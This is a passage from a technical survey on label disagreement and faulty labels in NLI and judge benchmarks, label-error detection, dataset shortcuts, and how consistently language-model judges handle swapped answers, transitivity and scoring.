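In *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another* (2023), Nighojkar, Laverghetta and Licato distinguish two reasons for choosing neutral. An annotator may find no strong evidence for either entailment or contradiction, as when the premise is about a woman on a beach and the hypothesis is about the colour of her hair. Or the annotator may find strong evidence for both. One of their examples is about which way two people face as they embrace. They usually face opposite directions, but they face the same way if one embraces the other from behind. SNLI's annotators were so divided on this example that it has no gold label.

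Nighojkar and colleagues report that neutral is the most common label among SNLI and MultiNLI pairs with less than 80% agreement, and the least common among pairs with perfect agreement. Neutral lies between the other two labels, which helps explain this. An annotator may label an entailment pair neutral because they are slightly stricter, or because they imagine two boys where someone else imagines one. Such differences rarely turn an entailment into a contradiction. The instructions don't make neutral any clearer, since they usually define it as "neither" or as something that "might be correct".

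Nighojkar and colleagues also tested whether models could learn to recognise disputed pairs. They trained five small models with four labels instead of three. Putting all disputed pairs under one "disagreement" label gave the worst results. Splitting neutral into high-agreement and low-agreement pairs worked better, but so did splitting entailment or contradiction. The experiment is a good argument against a catch-all label but only weak evidence that neutral has two meanings. It also used the level of agreement as a stand-in for annotators' reasons, which SNLI and MultiNLI don't record.

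The distinction between absent and conflicting evidence matters for contradiction symmetry. If there is no evidence either way, a judge has no good reason to return contradiction in either order of the two sentences. If the evidence points both ways, the judge may reasonably return contradiction in one order and neutral in the other, depending on which reading is more prominent, so a symmetry failure on such a pair is weak evidence of faulty logic.

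### Keeping every label

Nie and colleagues, like Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, recommend comparing models with the full distribution of human labels instead of the majority label. The distribution keeps information that a majority vote discards, and it helps testers choose items. If 98 of 100 people call a pair a contradiction, ambiguity probably doesn't explain why a judge changes its verdict after a swap.

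But logical rules apply to individual labels, and a distribution does not contain one. Taking the majority does not solve the problem, because majority labels can break a valid rule even when every annotator obeys it. Suppose three people label the pairs formed by sentences A, B and C:

| Annotator | A to B | B to C | A to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Entailment | Contradiction | Contradiction |
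| Second | Entailment | Neutral | Neutral |
| Third | Neutral | Contradiction | Neutral |
| Majority | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |

Each person's labels are consistent, but the majority labels break a chain rule, which requires A to contradict C. A judge that matched the majority on every pair would therefore have perfect accuracy and still fail the consistency check. Majority voting does not break contradiction symmetry if the same people label both orders consistently and a label needs more than half the votes.

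A distribution of labels also includes mistakes as well as reasonable readings, and unpopularity is a poor way to tell them apart. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels in their study by how few of ChaosNLI's 100 workers had chosen them, and only 35 of the 100 least popular were errors.

### Separating logic from common sense

Kalouli and colleagues propose recording the standard behind each label. They arrange the possible labels for a pair along what they call an ordered sense space. Labels that make no sense, such as entailment for "The woman is walking" and "The woman is sitting", are at one end, and the label a strict logician would give is at the other. Common-sense labels, which may differ from person to person, fall between them. For example, "A group of people is on a beach" is strictly neutral to "A group of people is near the sea", because lakes have beaches too, but most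 people would probably infer that the group is near the sea.

An annotator chooses a standard, either logic or common sense, picks the label that fits it, and can then do the same for the other standard. When the researchers labelled 3,138 SICK pairs this way, 307 received different labels for logic and common sense. Only 15 received more than one common-sense label. The range of possible common-sense readings therefore made little difference, although crowd workers might have varied more than the three colleagues did.

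The strict labels are the better basis for consistency checks, because common-sense inference doesn't follow the rules of strict entailment. "People are on a beach beside a Swiss lake" entails "People are on a beach", from which we would infer by common sense that they are near the sea. But nobody would infer that people beside a Swiss lake are near the sea, so the chain rule for entailment fails for common-sense inference.

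Contradiction symmetry can also fail if annotators treat "very unlikely" as a contradiction. If a woman bought a lottery ticket, it is very unlikely that she bought the winning one, but if she bought the winning one, she certainly bought a ticket.

The proposal's weakness is that "strict" has no precise definition, as Nighojkar and colleagues object. For example, Kalouli and colleagues consider "The man is painting" and "The man is drawing" a contradiction by strict logic, because he can't paint and draw the same picture at the same moment. Another logician could call the pair neutral, since neither sentence mentions a picture. Strict labels are supposed to produce complete agreement, but the three annotators reached a kappa of only 0.635 on the pairs they labelled by hand.

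Separating logical from common-sense standards helps less with contradictions than with entailments. In SICK, moving from logic to common sense added 155 entailments but only 22 contradictions. The researchers then asked crowd workers to label 100 disputed MultiNLI pairs, first as a judge in court and then as a person on the street. The majority label changed from neutral to entailment for 38 pairs and from neutral to contradiction for two. For a symmetry check, stating whether the sentences describe the same people and the same moment is probably more useful than separating the standards.

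A tester can combine the two approaches by collecting strict labels under stated conventions and leaving out pairs on which annotators still disagree. This requires more work. Kalouli and colleagues estimate that labelling by both standards takes 1.5 times as long as giving a single label.

### Can a panel of models replace the annotators?

Collecting 100 human labels per item is expensive, so researchers have tried panels of models instead. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) compared 32 models from ten companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, with the human labels in ChaosNLI. Each model labeled 1,000 items from each of the three sources, once per item.

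The researchers measured how far the panel's label shares were from the human shares. For each item, they squared the difference for each label and added the results, then averaged the totals over all items to get the error E. A random sample of people would also miss the full distribution by some amount. If h is the share of people who chose a label, the expected error for m people is:

J / m, where J is the average over items of (1 − the sum of h² over the labels)

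The panel is therefore worth J / E people. For MultiNLI, E was 0.197 and J about 0.454, so the 32 models were worth 2.3 people. They were worth 3.8 people for SNLI and 3.4 for αNLI. Five ordinary annotators should reproduce the distribution better than all 32 models. On 1,000 online comments that people had rated for toxicity, a different panel of 32 was worth only 1.5 people.

Adding more models would hardly help. Li, Yu and Li estimate that an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to 2.4 people on MultiNLI and 4.0 on SNLI, because the models share many of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found the same problem in a panel of nine models. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. In about half of these errors, the judges chose contradiction, which was the correct label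 for only 16.5% of all items. A panel with this bias would be a poor source of contradictory pairs for a symmetry check.

Choosing a panel's models carefully helps more than adding models. On MultiNLI, the five most accurate models were worth 2.1 people. Replacing up to two of them with less accurate but less similar models raised this to about 2.5, more than the full panel of 32 was worth. The researchers chose the replacements using the same items on which they measured the improvement, so the gain may be smaller on new items.

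A panel can be better at finding the majority label than these figures of two or three people suggest. Suppose people split 60, 30 and 10 over the three labels, and every model in a panel picks the most popular one. The panel has the right majority label, but its error is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26. J is 0.54 for this item, so the panel is worth only 2.1 people by this score. The score also penalises models for failing to reproduce human mistakes. Li, Yu and Li warn that their results are not general rates for replacing people with models.

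A model panel can't replace human annotators here, because it doesn't recover the range of human readings and may confirm the judge's mistakes if its members share errors with the judge under test. Models could still help find labels for people to review. Weber-Genzel and colleagues had GPT-4, now an old model, rate how well each explanation supported its label. Of the 100 labels it rated lowest, 46 were errors, compared with 47 of 100 chosen using the other annotators' votes and about 15 of 100 chosen at random.

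## How much do faulty labels distort the result of a check?

A faulty reference label can't change the number of violations in a check that only compares a judge's verdicts with each other. Li and colleagues, for example, tested BERT on random pairs of captions that had no labels. Unclear sentences can still raise the count, because a judge may treat two captions as describing one boy in the original order and two boys when the order is swapped.

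Labels affect the result when a tester uses them in either of these ways:

- **To choose the pairs.** Each violation is still a real conflict between two verdicts, but the violation rate depends on which pairs the labels let in. If a neutral pair is wrongly labelled contradictory, a judge that returns neutral in both orders passes, which lowers the rate. If the pair is unclear, the judge may change its reading, which raises the rate.
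- **To supply the expected answer.** If a test shows the judge only the reversed order and expects contradiction again, a wrong label turns a correct verdict into a violation.

### Calculating the distortion

Let e be the share of tested pairs with faulty labels, s the judge's violation rate on soundly labelled pairs, and f its violation rate on faulty ones. Then:

observed rate = (1 − e) × s + e × f

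Suppose 10% of the pairs have faulty labels, and a judge fails the check on 2% of the sound pairs and 40% of the faulty ones. The observed violation rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%, almost three times the rate on sound pairs. The faulty pairs account for 4.0 of those 5.8 points, or about 69% of the violations.

Faulty labels can also put two judges in the wrong order:

| Judge | Rate on sound pairs | Rate on faulty pairs | Observed rate |
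|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2% | 40% | 5.8% |
| Y | 4% | 15% | 5.1% |

Judge Y looks better overall, although it fails twice as often as judge X on the sound pairs. If 10% of the labels are faulty and judge X leads by 2 points on the sound pairs, it still scores lower overall when it does more than 18 points worse than judge Y on the faulty ones.

Faulty labels can easily make a better judge look worse when the label supplies the expected answer, because a better judge disagrees with more of the wrong labels. A judge that is always right fails on every faulty pair and no sound ones, so its observed failure rate is e, the share of pairs that are faulty. Any judge with a lower rate must have agreed with some of the wrong labels.

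A tester who knows the share of faulty labels (e) but not the rate on faulty pairs (f) can only calculate a range for the rate on sound pairs (s). If the observed rate is 5.8% and 10% of labels are faulty, s could be from zero to 6.4%. The check can therefore identify a very bad judge but can't show which of two good judges is better.

The formula applies to the global violation rate. For the conditional rate, e must be the share of faulty labels among the groups in which the rule's "if" part holds. Faulty labels affect more groups when a check combines labels. For example, if a tester derives the expected answer for A and C from the labels on two other pairs, and each label has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, 19% of the groups contain at least one faulty label.

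### How many labels are faulty?

The share of faulty labels can differ from one label type to another in the same dataset. *Grounded Textual Entailment* (Vu, Greco and colleagues, 2018) examined 527 pairs from SNLI's test set and rejected about 8% of the labels overall, but 16% of the contradiction labels. A symmetry check uses the contradiction pairs, so the formula needs their rate rather than the overall one.

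A later hand check of 300 SNLI pairs gave a different picture. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, found entailment to be the least reliable label:

| Label | Rejected by Vu and colleagues | Rejected by Proebsting and Poliak |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 7% | 13% |
| Neutral | 2% | 5% |
| Contradiction | 16% | 4% |

The gap for contradictions is unlikely to be due to chance, even with samples of 171 and 100 pairs. Different labeling conventions may explain it. Vu and colleagues note that SNLI can label almost unrelated sentences as contradictory, such as one about a person surfing in a wetsuit and one about a woman trying to sleep on her bed. That label is right if both sentences must describe the same photograph, but doubtful without that requirement.

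With the invented violation rates of 2% and 40%, the observed rate is 3.5% if 4% of the labels are faulty and 8.1% if 16% are. A tester therefore has to state the coreference assumption before estimating how many labels are faulty.

### Scores on original and corrected labels

SICK offers a direct test of the formula, because Kalouli and colleagues scored the same models on its original and corrected labels. These are accuracy scores, but the arithmetic is the same. The corrections, by the standard of strict logic, changed 575 of the 4,927 test labels, or 12%. The results for RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, were:

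| Labels used in training | Accuracy on original labels | Accuracy on corrected labels | Corrected labels, 4,352 unchanged pairs | Corrected labels, 575 changed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.5% | 83.9% | 92.4% | 19.5% |
| Corrected | 85.6% | 87.9% | 92.0% | 57.2% |

Measured against the corrected labels, the model trained on the original labels is 92.4% accurate on the unchanged pairs and 19.5% accurate on the changed pairs. The weighted average is 83.9%, as the formula predicts, and the changed pairs account for about 58% of the errors. The published scores also imply that the model gave the original label on roughly 76% of the changed pairs, so it had learned the original annotators' habits along with the task.

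Correcting the test labels also reverses the ranking of the two versions of RoBERTa. The version trained on the original labels leads by 4.9 points on the original test but trails by 4.0 on the corrected one. This doesn't prove that the corrections are right, since a model usually does best on labels like those it learned from. The pairs whose labels changed also seem hard in themselves, because even training on corrected labels raised accuracy on them only to 57.2%.

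Correcting the labels also changed the ranking of programs that reason by explicit rules. The better version of ccg2lambda scored 81.1% to GKR4NLI's 77% on the original labels, but 76.3% to GKR4NLI's 78.4% on the corrected ones. GKR4NLI and MonaLog each matched about 42% of the changed labels, compared with 23% to 26% for the other three programs. GKR4NLI and MonaLog may be better at logic, but members of the team that corrected SICK built both, so the programs may also reflect their builders' conventions.

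### Labels for fact-checking and medicine

Faulty labels also affect benchmarks for automated judges. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected 1,749 items from 14 fact-checking benchmarks, in which a judge decides whether a document supports a statement. They found 117 wrong labels (6.7%) and 159 ambiguous items (9.1%). After they corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous items, MiniCheck, a small model built for fact-checking, fell from second to fifth place among nine models. Its score rose from 73.4 to 81.2, but the score of OpenAI's o1 rose further, from 72.7 to 85.4.

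MiniCheck had benefited from the ambiguous items. On those alone, it scored 30.9 against the original labels, and o1 scored 9.4. Random guesses between two labels would score about 50. Both models scored lower because people inspected an item only if at least one of four large models had disagreed with its label. Seo and colleagues left those four models out of the ranking, but o1 probably resembles them more than MiniCheck does, so the selection may have exaggerated MiniCheck's fall.

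Labels written with the help of a model can be much worse. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2026) re-examined MedCalc-Bench, which tests how well models calculate medical scores from a patient's notes. GPT-4 had extracted facts from the notes, and scripts had calculated the labels from those facts. In one case GPT-4 seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin, and one script counted the same item twice.

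The researchers had five runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate each of the 1,047 test answers without seeing the original label. The runs agreed closely enough to give new labels for 887 items, and 286 of these conflicted with the original ones. They conclude that at least 27% of the test items probably have a wrong label or no computable answer.

Three physicians worked out the answers to 50 of the most disputed items. They agreed with the new label on 37 and with the original on 10. If the original labels were right at the same rate across all 286 conflicts, about 22% of the test labels would be wrong. The true share could be higher, because the 160 items without a new label were probably the hardest.

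Four leading models scored between 62% and 70% against the original labels, and 16 to 23 points higher against the new ones. Some of this gain could come from mistakes these models share with Gemini, but the physicians' answers suggest that most of it is real.

A model trained on faulty labels can also learn to repeat some of the faults. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3 8B, rewarding one for matching the original labels and the other for matching the new ones. Late in training, the first copy averaged 38.4% on the physicians' 50 answers and the second averaged 51.9%.

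### Correct labels that a judge can guess

A benchmark can mislead even if every label is correct, because surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting may reveal the answer. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained simple predictors on such features, using benchmarks that ask a judge to choose between two answers. Random guessing would match 50% of the labels, but the predictors matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, 62.4% of the labels in both RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and 54.7% of those in RM-Bench.

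According to Chen and colleagues, RewardBench's designers required the better answer to be no longer than the worse one, so that judges couldn't score well by preferring long answers. The rule evidently didn't cover every pair, because the better answer is longer in 40.3% of them. But it made the shorter answer more likely to be the better one, so always choosing the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time. Choosing by length came closest to chance on RM-Bench, because RM-Bench presents every pair in three different styles.

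A judge that always chose the shorter answer would also pass checks of answer order and transitivity, because length ranks answers consistently. Above-chance agreement with RewardBench would not reveal this flaw either. Chen and colleagues therefore propose reporting a benchmark's validation power, which is people's agreement with its labels minus a surface predictor's agreement with them. If the difference is near zero, a high score on the benchmark is no evidence that a judge understands the answers.

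The MT-Bench result is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues expected surface features to predict human votes less well than labels that depend on how each answer was produced, but they found the reverse. They say they can't tell whether their theory is incomplete or people's votes largely follow length. If votes follow length, that may be because the longer answers were better.

NLI researchers encountered the same problem years earlier. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier that was given only the hypothesis. It labeled 67% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, its accuracy was 52% to 54%.

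The clues came from the crowd workers' habits. Workers who wanted to write a false sentence quickly often used "nobody" or said that somebody was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. For true sentences they chose general words such as "animal" and "outdoors", both of which appear in the example in their instructions. Gururangan and colleagues stress that these habits don't make any label wrong, but the habits did inflate the scores of NLI models. The best of three models scored 93.4% on the pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest.

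Swapping the sentences exposes this shortcut because it moves the clue into the premise. When Wang and colleagues did this, accuracy on contradictory pairs fell by 17.7 points for InferSent but only 4.9 for KIM, which also used a database of word relations such as antonyms.

Swapping the two sentences does not reveal every shortcut. A model that returned contradiction whenever either sentence contained "nobody" would give the same answer in both orders. Accuracy can also drop for reasons other than shortcuts, such as the awkward order of "The man" and "A man" that Blanck and colleagues noticed.

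### Do the shortcuts persist?

Hypotheses written by language models contain stronger clues to their labels than those in SNLI. Proebsting and Poliak gave three language models nearly the same instructions as SNLI's crowd workers. A BERT classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored between 86% and 96% on the new datasets, compared with 72% on SNLI. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 pairs, mostly in hypotheses that contradicted the premise.

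The researchers nevertheless found that all 100 of the GPT-4 contradictions they checked were correct. Checking labels by hand therefore doesn't reveal whether a dataset contains shortcuts, so a tester who asks a model to write contradictory pairs should also train a classifier on the hypotheses alone.

*SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, appears to avoid the problem. Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 model scored only 21% to 29% when they saw just the hypothesis, below the 33% expected from guessing. This is weaker evidence if the models had not been trained on the dataset, because they would have had no chance to learn its particular clues. A model that sensibly answered neutral every time would score about 17% on this measure, whether or not the hypotheses contained clues.

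Models trained on NLI data still use clues in the hypothesis to predict the label. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) gave RoBERTa premises with no useful information, and the model's accuracy was still 23.3 points higher on hypotheses with known clues than on those without. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) gave less weight to examples with strong clues during training, but this reduced the model's agreement with a model that sees only the hypothesis by less than five points, from 49.85% to 45%.

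General-purpose models seem much less prone to hypothesis-only guessing, since four of them nearly always answered "neutral" when de Paiva and colleagues gave them irrelevant premises as a control. Such guessing is therefore unlikely to explain most of the symmetry failures in that study.

### Using checks to find faulty labels

A consistency check can test labels as well as verdicts. If a dataset's labels break a valid rule, at least one of them is wrong. Researchers found SICK's 611 asymmetric pairs and SNLI's 42 mislabelled identical pairs this way.

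This method misses pairs that have the same wrong label in both directions, and it can't test symmetry in datasets that label each pair in only one direction, such as SNLI.

A model's loss can rank every label in a dataset. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, describe the method:

1. Train a language model on one part of the dataset.
2. Have it give a probability p to the recorded label of each item in another part.
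3. Calculate the loss, −log p. A label with a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6.
4. Sort the items by loss and ask people to check those at the top.

To measure the yield on SNLI, Chong and colleagues replaced 5% of the labels with ones that a dissenting annotator had chosen. They then ranked the pairs using the average probabilities of three models. The table compares their results with two other ways of flagging labels:

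| Dataset | Why people checked the label | Amount checked | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI with 5% planted errors | High loss | Top 5% | 46% |
| SNLI with 5% planted errors | High loss | Top 10% | 34% |
| SICK | Logic programs did not confirm it | 3,138 pairs | 37% |
| Fact-checking items | Large models disagreed with it | 344 items | 34%, plus 46% ambiguous |

Checking SNLI pairs at random would find a planted error only 5% of the time. The ranking saves a lot of work because its top tenth contained 68% of all the planted errors. Seo and colleagues needed about four minutes for each fact-checking item, so inspecting 344 items instead of 1,749 saved them at least 90 hours.

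Real errors may be easier or harder to find than planted ones. Some of the dissenting SNLI labels were probably reasonable readings, so there would be no reason for a model to rank them as errors. For film reviews with their original labels, crowd workers failed to confirm 69% of the labels the method flagged.

Chong and colleagues also tested whether correcting labels helps people choose a better model. They added label errors to the film reviews and compared 40 versions of a model. The version that looked best on the faulty labels was actually tenth best. After they corrected the labels with the highest loss, the version that looked best was actually fourth best. With shopping reviews, however, the same procedure changed the choice from the best version to the fifth best, although the two had almost equal accuracy.

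### Correct but difficult items

Deleting every flagged item is risky because many flagged labels are correct. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs, 500 of them with faulty labels, and the loss method performs as it did on SNLI. The 1,000 pairs with the highest loss would contain about 340 faulty labels and 660 correct ones. Deleting all 1,000 would therefore remove the correctly labelled pairs that are hardest for the model.

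Suppose a judge fails on 200 of the 9,500 sound pairs, a violation rate of 2.1%, and 150 of those failures are among the 660 sound pairs in the top 1,000. If the tester deletes the top 1,000 pairs, the rate on the remaining sound pairs falls to 0.6%, although the judge hasn't changed, because the test has lost most of the items that revealed the judge's faults.

Deletion may also favour models similar to the one that did the cleaning, so Chong and colleagues warn against using their method to clean a benchmark that compares different families of models. Deleting easy items can create new clues to the correct label. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if researchers removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would remain mainly in neutral pairs and entailments.

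It is safer to have people relabel the flagged items without seeing the old label or the model's verdict, and to keep the difficult ones. Ambiguous items can go into a separate set with its own score. The tester should also check a random sample of the unflagged pairs to estimate e among them. In the invented dataset, 160 of the remaining 9,000 labels are still faulty, so a sample of 500 should contain about nine.

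## Are language models consistent when they grade and compare answers?

Swapping two answers should reverse a judge's verdict, because a preference has a direction and a contradiction doesn't. Let y(A, B) be 1 if the judge prefers A when it sees A first, −1 if it prefers B, and 0 if it declares a tie. The swap rule is then:

y(A, B) = −y(B, A)

The second rule is transitivity. Suppose a judge compares three explanations of why the sky is blue in pairs, and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the explanations have qualities a, b and c on a single scale, these verdicts require a > b, b > c and c > a. The first two imply a > c, which contradicts the third, so at least one verdict is wrong.

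A cycle also makes the winner arbitrary, because it depends on which pair the tester compares first. If the tester compares two of A, B and C, and then compares the winner with the third, the third wins.

Three comparisons without ties have eight possible outcomes, and two of them are cycles. A judge that chose at random would therefore produce a cycle in 25% of triples.

### Swapping answers and ranking them

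Feng and colleagues built a test suite called SAGE around these two rules. It has 650 questions, drawn from RewardBench 2 and from real conversations between people and chatbots, with six answers to each. In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, giving 30 verdicts per question, and may declare a tie.

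The first measure, intra-pair instability (IPI), is the share of pairs that break the swap rule:

IPI = pairs with y(A, B) ≠ −y(B, A) / all pairs

The second, weak total order violation (TOV), is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking, with ties allowed. These are the average results for five of the 13 judges, and for people:

| Judge | IPI, easy | IPI, hard | TOV, easy | TOV, hard |
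|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 1.09 | 4.08 |
| Qwen3 235B | 9.8% | 33.1% | 1.49 | 5.18 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 2.16 | 6.70 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.4% | 50.2% | 2.50 | 7.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 3.41 | 8.87 |
| Human annotators | 14.5% | 33.2% | 2.24 | 6.52 |

Every judge did much worse on the hard version, which is closer to reward-based training. According to the paper's abstract, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both failed in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. GPT-5-Chat's failure rate, however, was 43.6%. All these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

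TOV adds little to IPI. A ranking can't contain a pair that breaks the swap rule, so each such pair needs at least one change, and TOV must be at least 15 times IPI. For GPT-5-Chat on the hard version, that minimum accounts for 6.54 of the 6.70 changes. The judge's preferences could still be disorderly in other ways despite the small remainder, because when a pair has two conflicting verdicts, the calculation can keep whichever one fits the ranking, which can hide a cycle.

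TOV is still useful as a minimum number of errors. If the six answers have a true ranking, GPT-5-Chat got at least 6.7 of 30 verdicts (22%) wrong per hard question, on average.

The human figures come from 20 graduate-level annotators, who judged 50 questions from each version. On the hard version, only Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 235B had a lower IPI than the annotators. But the comparison is unfair to the annotators. Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of each pair to different people, so the human score also includes disagreement between people, while each model's score reflects only its own inconsistency.

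IPI and TOV also correlate with the judges' error rates on labelled benchmarks. Across the 13 judges, the rank correlation for IPI was 0.80 on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where a wrong answer is written to look appealing, and 0.89 on RewardBench 2. The correlations for TOV were almost the same. The judges range from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, so differences in general ability could explain much of the correlation.

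*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) also reports that better judges changed their preferred answer less often when the two answers were swapped. On LLMBar, Qwen3 1.7B did so on 32% of pairs, compared with 12% to 15% for four releases of MiniMax's M2 model.

### Why a low cycle rate can affect many documents

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, looked for cycles in verdicts on news summaries. They used eight summaries of each of 30 articles from SummEval, a dataset of summaries with human ratings. Four judges compared every pair on four criteria, three times each. On average, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples of summaries formed a cycle, depending on the judge and the criterion. Yet 33% to 67% of the articles had at least one cycle.

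The two figures are compatible because eight summaries form 56 triples. If each triple had an independent 0.8% chance of being a cycle, an article would have at least one with this probability:

1 − (1 − 0.008)⁵⁶ ≈ 36%

Llama 3.1 70B had this average rate for coherence, and 33% of its articles contained a cycle. At higher rates, the formula overestimates how many articles contain a cycle. Mistral Small's rate for coherence was 4.1%, for which the formula predicts a cycle in 90% of articles, but only 50% had one. Its cycles were concentrated in some articles and made up 30% of the triples in the worst one.

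We should expect some concentration, because one wrong verdict can create several cycles. Suppose a judge compares every pair of eight summaries correctly, except that it prefers the worst to the best. Each of the six summaries in between then forms a cycle with those two. If the judge's only error is instead to reverse two neighbours in the ranking, no cycle appears, so the check misses the error.

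Fluency fared worst overall. These figures are averages over the four judges:

| Criterion | Triples that form a cycle | Articles with a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 2.9% | 58% |
| Factual consistency with the article | 2.2% | 50% |
| Relevance | 2.1% | 48% |
| Coherence | 2.1% | 45% |

The cycles only weakly support Gupta and Kumar's conclusion that the criterion matters more than the judge, and their grouping of factual consistency with fluency as unreliable. Apart from fluency, the criteria differ by no more than five percentage points in the share of articles with cycles, or one or two articles out of 30. Mistral Small had cycles on more articles for factual consistency than for fluency. Almost all the summaries were fluent, so judges often had to choose between summaries of nearly equal fluency, and the instructions didn't allow a tie.

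The study made 40,320 calls, exactly enough for three per pair, so it can't have tested both orders of each pair equally. This matters because position bias can hide cycles. A judge that always picks the first answer looks perfectly transitive if the tester always shows A before B, B before C, and A before C.

The same effect may explain a result in *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024), published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. The paper measured transitivity as the share of randomly chosen sets of five items whose verdicts contained no cycle. A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would score about 12%, because only 120 of the 1,024 possible outcomes for the ten pairs are rankings. On the coherence of SummEval summaries, ten models scored between 82.5% and 96.2%. Mistral 7B scored 95.1%, but it kept the same preference on only 59.9% of pairs when the order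 of the two summaries was swapped, compared with 50% for coin tosses.

Liu and colleagues also tested negation. A judge that picks summary A when asked which of two is better should pick B when asked which is worse. Llama 3 8B did so in only 48.9% of cases, about the rate of guessing, although it scored 91.0% for transitivity. Passing one consistency check is therefore poor evidence that a judge will pass the others. DeepSeek's chat model scored 84.9% for negation on summaries and 91.1% on a more objective task, putting the events of a story in order.

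The highest cycle rates come from Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Who can we trust?*, a study of eight small open-weight judges. Its measure is:

cycle rate = triples that form a cycle / all triples

For "engagingness", one of four criteria for chatbot replies, the average rate was 0.44, well above the 0.25 expected from coin tosses. Each conversation had six replies, so if every pair had one winner, at most 8 of the 20 triples could form a cycle, a rate of 0.40. The average exceeds that maximum, so the count must also include swap failures, in which the winner of a pair depended on the order of the replies.

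### Scores, choices and explanations

A judge can also score each answer separately, and those scores may conflict with its choices when it compares two answers directly. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts a conflict if the higher-scored answer doesn't win the direct comparison, or if two answers have equal scores but one wins. With answers scored from 1 to 5, GPT-4o's scores conflicted with its choices on 28.0% of 10,800 pairs, and Llama 3.1 70B's did on 23.3%.

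The second kind of conflict isn't really a logical error. A five-point scale can't give six answers six different scores, so a judge may reasonably give two answers a 4 and still prefer one of them. Preferring the lower-scored answer is harder to justify, but the conflict rate counts both kinds together.

*TrustJudge* therefore makes the scores finer by having the judge use a 100-point scale and averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each. For example, suppose a judge gives one answer a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and gives another a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. Both would normally receive a 4, but their averages are 4.4 and 3.6. This cut the conflict rate to 22.6% for GPT-4o and 14.9% for Llama 3.1 70B, though the remaining conflicts can't all be due to a coarse scale.

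Feng and colleagues also checked whether judges' scores agreed with their choices in direct comparisons. Even with GPT-5-Chat, the most consistent judge, the answer with the higher average score won the direct comparison in only 78% of easy pairs and 42% of hard ones. Tied scores probably explain part of the drop, since answers from the same model are often similar.

A judge's explanation should support its verdict. If a critique describes an answer as meeting a criterion but the verdict is that it fails, the two can't both be right. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of consistency in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. A judge assessed answers to medical and scientific questions against one criterion at a time. A separate model, GPT-OSS-120B, then read the answer, criterion, critique and verdict, and decided whether the critique supported the verdict.

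In seven of eight settings, the critique and verdict agreed more often when the judge gave the verdict first, possibly because the judge can then write a critique to fit the verdict. If so, their agreement is not evidence that the critique's reasons produced the verdict. The auditor is also an automated judge, so some mismatches may be the auditor's mistakes.

The study also trained models on the verdicts. Giving the verdict first produced the best model in 12 of 16 comparisons. Scores from 0 to 10 produced a better model than true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16, even though the critiques supported the scores less often than the true-or-false verdicts in seven of eight settings. A judge whose explanations fit its verdicts better is therefore not always more useful for training.

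### Near-ties, noise and mixed criteria

The main objection to these tests is that a cycle need not be a fault of logic. If answers are almost equally good, small random variations in the verdicts will create cycles. Qian and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of comparisons, which gives each answer a strength s and sets the probability that A beats B at:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

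This model gives each answer a single strength score, so a judge that fits it has orderly preferences. Suppose the judge prefers A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time. The model then implies that it prefers A to C 84% of the time. If the judge compares each pair only once, its verdicts still form a cycle in 15% of trials.

Repeated sampling helps to identify such cases. The table compares this judge with one that is indifferent between three answers and one whose preferences really do form a cycle. It shows how often a test would find a cycle if every verdict were an independent draw:

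| Judge | One verdict per pair | Majority of 15 verdicts | Winner needs at least 12 of 15, otherwise a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orderly but noisy (70%, 70%, 84%) | 15% | 0.3% | Under 0.1% |
| Indifferent (50% for each pair) | 25% | 25% | Under 0.1% |
| Cyclic (prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, 90% each) | 73% | Nearly 100% | 84% |

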